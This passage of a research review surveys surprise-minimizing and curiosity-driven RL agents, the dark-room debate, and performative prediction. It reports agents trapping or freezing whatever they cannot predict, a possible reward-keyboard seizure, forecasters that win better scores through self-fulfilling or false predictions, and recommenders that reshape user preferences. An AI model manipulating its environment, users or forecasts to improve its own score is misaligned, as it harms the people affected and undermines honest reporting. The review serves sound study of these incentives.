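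One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows how much that exception can matter. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, and an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that a fair coin is not making the choices, which is also an unprecedented event. A very pessimistic agent will probably not take the step that first causes this event, so the mentor must usually cause it, with an ordinary toss that completes a pattern the agent began.

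Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability, causing an unprecedented event does not help the agent get reward. Such an agent would have no reason to reduce its uncertainty by taking control of something that no one had controlled before. They apply similar reasoning to an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing it, because it could learn whether its reward depends on the keyboard or on people's satisfaction. A pessimistic agent would consider the possibility that only satisfaction counts, and would leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter describe this last argument as informal and do not regard the matter as settled.

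## Agents rewarded for making their surroundings predictable

A pessimistic agent may control its surroundings to protect its reward, as the delivery robot does when it closes the door to the stairs. Some researchers have built agents whose only reward is for keeping their surroundings predictable. These agents minimize surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigned to what the agent observed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

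Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to play video games and balance simulated robots this way. When the agent reaches a state s, it receives this reward:

reward = log p(s)

Here p is a density model, a probability distribution that the agent fits to the states it has visited since the episode began. The agent earns the most reward in states that resemble earlier ones. Its average surprise is at least the entropy of the states it visits, so it can keep surprise low only by staying within a narrow range of states.

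The density model can be very simple. In Tetris, it records how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty 90 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.11 nats for leaving it empty and 2.3 nats for filling it.

Because the model changes at every step, the same state can earn different rewards at different times, so the rules would seem to keep changing to a standard learning algorithm. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the current state, the model's parameters and the number of states so far. The number matters because a new observation moves an average of 4 earlier ones a fifth of the way toward it, but an average of 99 only a hundredth of the way. With this information, the agent can also plan to change its own model by accepting surprising states now so that later ones will seem familiar.

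### The shelter

Berseth and colleagues illustrate such a plan with a robot that stands outside in changing weather and builds a shelter. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of weather, so each step outside brings 1.39 nats of surprise. Suppose also that the robot's model gives the unfamiliar inside of the shelter a probability of 0.01, so entering brings 4.6 nats. If the robot then expects the same scene at every step, it has almost no further surprise. Staying outside brings a total of 4.2 nats after three steps and 5.5 after four, so by the fourth step the robot has less total surprise if it enters the shelter.

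The benefit would take longer if the robot estimated probabilities by counting past states. After 20 steps outside, its second step in the shelter would still carry a penalty of about 2.9 nats, and the shelter would take about 20 steps to produce a net benefit. Such a robot has more reason to change its surroundings early in an episode, when it has few past states to outweigh and plenty of time to benefit.

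### Games and falling robots

Berseth and colleagues expected their method to produce useful behavior only in unstable environments, where disruptive events keep creating new situations even if the agent does nothing purposeful. In a stable environment, an idle agent sees little change anyway. To measure how stable an environment was, they compared a SMiRL agent and a novelty-seeking agent with a random agent. The table shows the entropy of each agent's states minus that of the random agent's states. A negative sum of the two differences indicates an unstable environment.

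| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom (Take Cover) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play creates nearly as much disorder as seeking novelty does, and reducing that disorder takes skill. The reverse is true in Berzerk, where random play is almost as orderly as an agent can manage and creating disorder takes skill.

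The Tetris agent played on a small board, 4 squares wide and 10 high. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. Two novelty-seeking agents played worse and worse because they kept making new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows. In both Doom games, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty seekers again got worse with training.

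Three other tests used a simulated humanoid robot. In the first, the robot started out sliding toward a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. In the second, it learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. In the third, it learned to jump forward on a platform that moved backward. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tests, whereas novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

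These successes depended partly on how Berseth and colleagues set up the training. In Doom, their agents at first learned to end the game as soon as possible, because every new game began in a similar state. The researchers had to turn on "god mode", which kept the agent alive. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers changed the game to clear the board after a loss but continue the episode, with the density model still counting the earlier states. An agent that minimizes surprise therefore has reason to survive only if dying leads to less predictable states.

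The haunted-house test comes closest to the shelter example. Enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room if it finds doors whose positions change every episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. A reward for predictability can therefore favor a search that is surprising at first, but the agent may never discover that the search is worthwhile.

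### Finding things and fixing them in place

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can lower its surprise by looking away from whatever moves. To prevent this, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, measured predictability by the agent's beliefs about the world, including the parts out of sight. Their agent learns a model that turns past images and actions into a belief q_t, a probability distribution over hidden states of the world at step t. The average of these beliefs over an episode is q̄, and the objective is to make the entropy of q̄ as low as possible. By a standard identity, that entropy has two parts:

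H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of D(q_t‖q̄)

The entropy H(q_t) measures how unsure the agent is at a given moment, and the divergence D(q_t‖q̄) measures how much its belief at that moment differs from its average belief. The agent lowers the entropy by finding out where things are, and the divergence by keeping them in place.

Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of a wandering goat. Suppose it spends equal time in each of four fields. The table shows both terms in nats.

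| What the agent does | Uncertainty at each step | Change over time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the goat | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Follows the goat | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Finds the goat and fences it in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fence lowers the total. Following the goat tells the agent where the goat is at every step, but it does not lower the total because the goat keeps moving.

Rhinehart and colleagues left this objective's penalty for uncertainty at each step out of the reward for their main agent, IC2, to encourage exploration. The remaining reward, −D(q_t‖q̄), penalizes only change over time. In the goat example, however, this reward is as high for an agent that ignores the goat as for one that fences it in. The argument from the objective therefore doesn't fully explain why IC2 agents look for things, and the support for IC2 comes mainly from experiments.

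Rhinehart and colleagues tested the agents in three environments without task rewards. The first is a grid with an empty room and a busy room, where the agent can permanently freeze moving particles that it can see. The large version is a 15-by-15 grid with five particles, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The second environment is a three-dimensional room with a bouncing box that the agent can freeze or trap against a wall. The third is a Doom arena where the agent turns on the spot and shoots approaching monsters.

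IC2 agents found and froze the particles, captured the box and shot the monsters. In several environments they performed nearly as well as experts that had privileged information. SMiRL agents that treated each image as the complete state tended to hide from moving objects, often in the empty room. Agents rewarded for learning where things were found the objects and watched them, but did not stop them.

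An agent penalized for both uncertainty and change shot the monsters it could see, then kept looking at the part of the arena it had just cleared. IC2 agents kept turning and shot monsters more reliably. When Rhinehart and colleagues added a reward for information to the two penalties, the agent often trapped the box against a wall without freezing it. They suggest this was because a box that could still move a little gave the agent more information.

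Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with such rewards would probably learn to trap or disable each other if placed together. An agent among living things might trap or destroy them unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. Their experiments support part of this warning, since the agents immobilized whatever was hard to predict. But the agents had a built-in action for doing so, and the particles and boxes could not resist.

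### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms survive by keeping their long-run surprise low. The standard objection is that an organism following this principle should also find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas real animals play and explore.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, present the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who represents Friston, answers that surprise depends on an organism's model of the world as well as on what it senses. Evolution and development give organisms built-in expectations, and most animals do not expect to sit in dark rooms, although cave animals do and therefore stay in the dark.

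Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest equally among 20 scenes in a meadow. The animal's surprise is then 4.6 nats at each moment in unchanging darkness but only 3.0 nats at each moment in the meadow, even though the meadow is more varied.

This reply works only if the agent has expectations that experience does not quickly erase. A SMiRL agent starts with no such expectations and fits its model to whatever it sees, so a dark room soon stops being surprising. The information theorist in the dialogue maintains that the dark room is the best choice for an agent whose probabilities are simply the frequencies of what it has sensed.

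Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, likewise argue that Friston's answer does not help agents without built-in preferences. They tested SMiRL on two small grids. In a maze where nothing else moved, its best success rate at reaching the exit averaged 1 percent, compared with 100 percent for two curiosity-driven agents. On a grid with randomly moving butterflies, SMiRL caught 2.71 per episode, compared with 2.29 for an agent walking at random and 3.26 for one of the curiosity-driven agents. Surprise minimization therefore isn't always the better choice, even in an unstable environment.

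A designer can supply the missing expectations. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of desired Tetris boards into the density model before play began, and the agent built matching box and checkerboard patterns. Recordings of walking helped the humanoid robot learn to walk with fewer falls. But the agent's behavior depends on the designer's choice of examples, which work much like a goal. If the model keeps adding the states the agent visits, a long enough stay in a dark room would also outweigh the examples.

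Whether built-in expectations explain human behavior is more controversial. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) point out that hunger alone would not make a surprise minimizer leave the room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. They also doubt that people leave because they predict they will, a claim that may be false if taken literally. If any behavior can count as fulfilling a prediction, the theory fits everything people do, including dancing and giving to charity, without explaining any of it.

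Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* that an organism's body and environment determine its first expectations, such as having enough blood sugar, and that it acts to make these optimistic predictions come true. Once researchers have specified the organism and its surroundings, they can derive testable predictions from the theory. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimizing surprise over the long run has to learn about the world first, so it will leave the room even if that is surprising in the short run.

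In their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that an optimistic prediction is a prediction of what someone wants, so the theory depends on the desires it was supposed to replace. They also object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how long the long run is.

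Neither reply works for an artificial agent that has no built-in expectations and whose only goal is to minimize surprise. It lacks the optimistic predictions that one reply depends on. Learning about the outside world wouldn't help it if it could stay in a perfectly predictable room forever, because it would have no future surprise to reduce. Such learning could help if the room might change or the agent might someday have to leave.

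### Known randomness

Surprise minimization differs from ambiguity aversion because it penalizes all unpredictability, including randomness with known odds. Furutanpey and Dustdar use a standard formula that divides the expected surprise of the next state into a part the agent can remove by learning and a part it cannot:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible surprise

The table applies the formula to one draw from each of three urns. The agent considers the two possible mixes in the 20/80 urn equally likely. All figures are in nats.

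| Urn | Expected surprise | Removable by learning | Irreducible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known to be 50% red | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Either 20% or 80% red | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Known to be 90% red | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

For a single draw, a surprise minimizer is indifferent between the known 50/50 urn and the 20/80 urn, while an ambiguity-averse agent betting on red prefers the known 50/50 urn. If the surprise minimizer will draw many times with replacement, it prefers the 20/80 urn, because it will learn the mix and its surprise will fall to about 0.50 nats per draw.

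A surprise minimizer refilling an urn would use balls of a single color, even if that meant losing every bet, while an ambiguity-averse agent would choose the mix that pays best. If the ambiguity-averse agent knew the odds of how the particles in Rhinehart and colleagues' grid would move, it would also have no reason to freeze them unless their movement affected its payoff.

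## Curiosity, information gain and how they differ from surprise minimization

A surprise minimizer such as SMiRL has no reason to learn about anything it can avoid. Other researchers reward their agents for exploring. They call this reward intrinsic because the agent calculates it from its own experience, without a score for completing a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards, sorted into families based on the agent's predictions, the states it visits, and what its actions can bring about.

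### Four rewards

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines prediction error as the surprise of what follows an action, −log p(next observation | current observation, action), where p is the probability the agent predicted. The agent receives more reward when its prediction is worse.

State novelty depends on how often the agent has seen a state, whether or not the agent could predict it. A common measure is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen the state before.

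Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If the agent assigns probabilities to several possible worlds, its reward is D(new beliefs‖old beliefs), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before the observation.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. It is the largest value of H(O) − H(O | A) over all ways of choosing A, where O is the later observation and A is the action or sequence of actions. If each of four buttons turns a lamp a different color, the agent's empowerment is two bits, even if it never presses them.

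Suppose an agent spends 100 steps with one of three objects. A television shows one of eight channels at random at every step. A sealed box contains a marble that is equally likely to be red or blue. A lamp turns whichever of four colors the agent selects, and the agent selects each color equally often. The agent already knows how the television and the lamp work. The table shows the agent's expected total reward with each object. Rewards are in bits, except for state novelty, which has no unit.

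| Reward | Television | Box | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| State novelty | 46 | 19 | 35 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 200 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error or state novelty would watch television. An agent rewarded for information gain would open the box, and one rewarded for empowerment would stay with the lamp.

### The noisy television

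Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, mostly video games. One version scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and another agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. In Doom, the same predictable restart had led SMiRL agents to end the game as soon as possible.

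Some things stay unpredictable however much an agent learns, which is a problem when prediction error is the reward. Even with a perfect model, the agent's average reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so it seeks out whatever is most random. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the last one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training. The same problem can arise without true randomness, because an agent will be just as attracted to something its model is too simple to predict.

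One proposed remedy is to have the agent predict only the features of the world that its actions affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails if the agent can control the TV with a remote. Another approach counts the agent's visits to each state and gives it a bonus that shrinks as visits repeat. This worked reliably in small grid worlds, but it is impractical when nearly every image is new, as with TV static.

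Another remedy, random network distillation, rewards the agent for its errors in predicting how a fixed, randomly generated neural network will respond to the current image. The network's output isn't random, but the agent can still mispredict it when it sees a new image of static. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this method in a maze where the agent could watch static at any time. Agents with this bonus did worse than agents with no curiosity bonus, which scored 0.85 on average. Adding a memory of past surprises and rewarding only new kinds of surprise raised the score to about 0.9.

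In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward agents for learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error from one version of the agent's model to the next. Watching static doesn't improve the model's predictions, so it earns no reward on average. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Their agents explored more of a noisy maze than agents with competing rewards.

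Prediction error still works well in many environments. Keller and colleagues let agents explore without a task, then tested how useful the agents' learned models were for new tasks. Rewards based on prediction did best overall. In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards, while many rewards related to novelty or empowerment did no better than random exploration.

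### Surprise now for less surprise later

Information gain avoids the television because it equals expected surprise minus the irreducible part:

I(θ; s′) = H(s′) − E_θ[H(s′ | θ)]

Here s′ is the next observation and θ is the unknown truth about how the world works. H(s′) is the entropy of the agent's overall prediction, and the second term is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ. For the television, both terms are three bits, so the gain is zero. For the box, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the gain is one bit.

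This identity explains how an agent can seek surprise now and have less of it later. Suppose one urn is known to be 90 percent red, so each draw with replacement has an expected surprise of 0.47 bits, which learning can't reduce. The balls in a second urn are all the same color, equally likely to be any of eight. The first draw from it brings three bits of surprise, and later draws bring none. An agent rewarded for information gain draws from the second urn, because the first draw from it provides three bits of information and draws from the first urn provide none. An agent that minimizes its total surprise also chooses the second urn if it has to make at least seven draws, since seven draws from the first urn would bring 3.3 bits.

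The two agents behave differently if there is also an urn known to contain only red balls. The surprise minimizer always draws from that urn, so it never learns the color in the second urn. The agent rewarded for information gain still draws from the second urn once. After that, it has nothing left to learn and is indifferent among all three urns.

Information gain is hard to calculate in realistic settings because the agent needs probabilities for every possible world. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether a sequence model that learns from its input without retraining could estimate it. They proved that no formula using a finite number of the model's predictions is correct on average in every environment. But a good approximation is possible over long sequences if each outcome depends only on the latest action and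 the unknown θ, as in a series of separate experiments.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory built on Friston's free-energy principle, combines information gain with preferences. The agent chooses plans with low expected free energy, which Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, write as:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the divergence D(predicted states‖preferred states), so it is low when the agent expects to end up in the states it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations given the true state. If a dim lamp makes the agent misread which of two positions an object is in 20 percent of the time, the ambiguity is 0.72 bits, and a brighter lamp that prevents all errors reduces it to zero. Novelty is the expected information gain about θ, the fixed rules that govern the world.

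These names are misleading for anyone used to decision theory. "Ambiguity" here means noise with known odds, which an economist would call risk. Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which model is right, which appears here in the novelty term. Because of the minus sign, the agent seeks out this uncertainty to resolve it.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) shows that the sum of risk and ambiguity can also be written as minus the sum of two values. Extrinsic value is how well the expected observations fit the agent's preferences, and epistemic value is the expected information gain about the current hidden state. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), an agent without preferences maximizes information gain, and one that ignores the value of information maximizes expected utility. However, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that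 the epistemic term can discourage exploration, depending on how programmers define its distributions.

Nuijten and de Vries tested the theory in a maze where the goal is in one of two places. The agent earns 1 for ending at the right place with its controls set correctly, −1 for the wrong place, and 0.33 for settling in a safe spot. A cue reveals the right place but takes a step to visit. Agents without a term for information did not seek the cue. Agents with one reached the goal reliably only if their plans could adapt later actions to what happened.

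If the two places are equally likely, guessing earns zero on average, so the cue raises the best achievable reward from 0.33 to 1. That increase is enough to make an ordinary reward maximizer visit the cue, provided it correctly anticipates what it will learn, so an information term isn't strictly necessary here.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose a direction. Before each episode, their method, S-Adapt, selects either SMiRL's reward, log p(s), or its opposite, −log p(s). It treats this as a bandit problem with two arms and scores each choice by how far the agent moved the entropy of its states away from that of a random agent:

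score = |entropy of the agent's states − entropy of a random agent's states| / entropy of a random agent's states

If random behavior produces an entropy of 100, seeking surprise raises it to 130, and avoiding surprise lowers it to 90, then seeking scores 0.3 and avoiding scores 0.1. S-Adapt will then mostly seek surprise.

In a maze where nothing else moves, S-Adapt learned to seek surprise and found the exit, while an agent that only avoided surprise stood still. In Tetris, S-Adapt learned to avoid surprise and kept the game going. In another environment, butterflies move randomly around a grid, and the agent catches a butterfly by reaching it, which removes a source of change. On the large map, S-Adapt learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

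On the small map, S-Adapt instead learned to dodge the butterflies. A random agent catches many of them there by accident, so catching the rest changes the entropy no more than dodging does. On the large map, S-Adapt also dodged the butterflies when they were dense, but it caught nearly all of them when they were very sparse and kept switching between the two at densities in between. S-Adapt therefore favors whatever the agent can change most, which need not be useful or teach it anything.

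### One reward for exploring and settling down

Furutanpey and Dustdar wanted a single reward that would produce both behaviors without a switch. Their method, PRIME, aims at this quantity:

information gain − λ × irreducible surprise

While there is much to learn, the first term outweighs the penalty and the agent explores. Once it has learned how a region works, only the penalty remains, so it prefers actions with predictable results. With λ at 0.5, the first draw from the urn with eight possible colors is worth 3 and later draws are worth 0, while a draw from the urn known to be 90 percent red is always worth −0.23, so the agent explores the unknown urn and then stays with it.

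The penalty can also deter learning. A draw from an urn that is either 20 or 80 percent red brings 0.28 bits of information and 0.72 bits of irreducible surprise. The draw's net value is −0.08, so an agent that considered only that draw would avoid it. To prevent this, PRIME reduces the penalty when the agent can expect more novelty in the next few steps.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on the butterfly grid and maze used to test SMiRL. PRIME caught an average of 3.47 butterflies per episode, more than either SMiRL or random network distillation. An agent rewarded when several models disagreed caught 1.72, fewer than an agent moving at random. In the maze, PRIME's best success rate averaged 79 percent, but it had fallen to 4 percent by the end of training. The theory predicts this drop, because an agent that has learned the maze and has no task has no reason to reach the exit.

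The results don't show that a preference for quiet made PRIME catch butterflies. Instead of true information gain, PRIME used a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same square with the same number of butterflies left. Catching a butterfly changes that number, so every square counts as new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this novelty was the main incentive and that their tests did not require the agent to avoid persistent noise. Random network distillation also succeeded in both environments.

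### The alarm machine

An agent that maximizes an exploration reward perfectly may still not gather the best evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play keeps the display on, with digits that respond to the agent's buttons and colors that change at random. The agent already knows how the display works and can observe the alarm in both modes.

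Inspection provides strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can simulate the display it missed and add its own record of the alarm. Playing doesn't let an agent reconstruct the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

| Reward | Choice | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State novelty (counts) | Play | Any fixed period of at least 64 steps |
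| Prediction error | Play | Any discounting of future rewards |
| Empowerment | Play | Any discounting, or the long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspection | Any fixed period, or any discounting |

Play keeps producing varied and unpredictable displays. These earn rewards for novelty and prediction error but reveal nothing about the alarm. Play also preserves the agent's control over the digits, which amounts to one bit of empowerment whenever the display is about to change.

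Information gain favors inspection because inspection provides information sooner. The agent initially gives the alarm a 50 percent chance of never ringing, a 25 percent chance of ringing at the first opportunity, 12.5 percent at the next, and so on, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. Inspection removes one bit immediately. An agent that plays also gains two bits on average if it waits forever, so the two modes tie without discounting or a deadline.

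The agent's reward also depends on how it measures its changes of belief. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, one option reveals four random bits at once and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. The table shows the total undiscounted reward under three measures.

| Measure | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
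| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3.00 |

With absolute changes, the agent earns more by learning less, because several small revisions add up to more than one large one.

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and squared changes always favor strictly better evidence if the agent considers a finite number of worlds, gives each a positive probability, and adds up its rewards without discounting. With infinitely many worlds, more conditions are needed because the agent's average uncertainty can vanish while some possibilities remain unsettled, as with the alarm. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can calculate it.

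An agent that minimized prediction error would also inspect, but mainly because inspecting blanks the display. The result would change if inspecting left the display on and playing turned it off. Knowing the answer would reduce the agent's surprise about the alarm by at most one bit, while each random color would add one bit. If the display had more than one color to show, the agent would give up the answer and play to turn the display off. A reward for information gain would still favor inspection.

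### Which drive resembles ambiguity aversion

Information gain most closely matches an ambiguity-averse agent's demand for information, because both depend on uncertainty about which model is right and disappear once the agent knows the odds. If the agent knows the odds of each image on a television, ambiguity aversion gives it no reason to watch. Similarly, controlling a lamp it already understands would not reduce its ambiguity.

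The resemblance is limited because information gain does not depend on what is at stake. If an urn has one of two equally likely mixes, learning which one always provides one bit, whether the mixes are 40 and 60 percent red or all black and all red. Before betting on a color, the ambiguity-averse agent with a square-root curve would pay about seven times as much for that bit in the second case as in the first, and it might pay nothing if it had no bet to make. Expected information gain is also never negative, whereas a maxmin agent may pay to avoid hearing the color of a ball from the 21-ball urn.

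The two drives conflict when the agent can learn only by taking the uncertain option. Ellsberg's subjects preferred the known urn, but an agent rewarded only for information gain would draw from the unknown one. A bonus for information could therefore free a cautious agent from a certainty trap. The ambiguity-averse monopolist valued the low price $1.60 more than the high one, so a bonus worth more than $1.60 would have made it try the high price.

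## Prediction systems that can influence what they predict

SMiRL agents make their surroundings predictable because their designers reward them for it. A system scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts can have the same incentive if the forecasts affect what happens.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a store will run out of a product. If it announces 50 percent, shoppers stay calm and the chance is 50 percent. If it announces 95 percent, they rush to buy and the chance rises to 95 percent. Suppose also that the forecaster is scored by quadratic loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the store runs out, 0 if it doesn't). When the true chance equals the forecast p, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.0475 for the second. The forecaster therefore scores better by announcing 95 percent, even if everyone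 would prefer to avoid the shortage.

Both forecasts are accurate and both give known odds, so neither dishonesty nor ambiguity aversion explains the preference. A forecaster with no dislike of uncertainty would still have it if it chose the forecast with the best expected score.

### Why accuracy scores can reward false forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term "performative" for predictions that influence their own target. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure a model's performance by its average loss on the data that result from using it:

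performative risk of θ = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data those settings lead to. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

In a version of their coin example, the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because it makes the chance exactly 75 percent, and its expected loss is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 percent is not stable, because it makes the chance 76.7 percent, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.1833. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate but the coin more predictable, and the second effect on the loss is larger.

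Repeated retraining would not lead to this exaggeration. A model that starts at 50 percent and is repeatedly refitted to the latest data moves to 70, 74 and then 74.8 percent, approaching 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not shift too much when the model changes.

Forecasters are usually scored with proper scoring rules, such as quadratic loss, under which reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that forecasts don't influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability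 p, the actual probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The table applies quadratic loss to this formula.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of a bank run are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Of these, 10 and 90 percent tie for the best score, although the bank is probably safe with the first and probably collapses with the second. A false forecast that a run is certain scores better than all three.

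Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one, even when only one forecast would be honest. If an event has two possible outcomes and forecasts have limited influence, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired. Such a rule penalizes errors at some probabilities far more heavily than the same errors at others, and it still favors an extreme forecast when several would be honest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

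A forecaster with a good record may still have influenced the events it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

### Which training methods exploit the incentive

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. But a learning system does not necessarily exploit every opportunity to improve its score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested which training methods lead a system to exploit this one. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by its own behavior. The paper calls an incentive for such a shift hidden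 if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent.

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. The model can thus make a later prediction easier by accepting an extra squared error of at least 0.25 now.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never made their own data easier to predict. They often did when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has made its data easier to predict is more likely to survive this selection, even though its individual training reduces only its current error. Larger populations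 and more frequent selection made the behavior more common.

In a second test, cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training again produced the unwanted behavior, in this case cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs, even with no selection among learners. The Q-learning agent usually repeated its last action. It therefore mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, which hid the immediate advantage of defecting.

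They also built a simulated news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user. Because the researchers built some shift into the simulation, the experiment is evidence only of how much the training method added.

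*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the incentive could take effect. A model might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores before choosing one, or companies might keep whichever systems score best. A model trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once people use its forecasts.

### Do recommendation systems make users more predictable?

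The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms that maximize clicks already do so by changing users' preferences to make users more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. A 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls Russell's argument a "bold and surprising claim."

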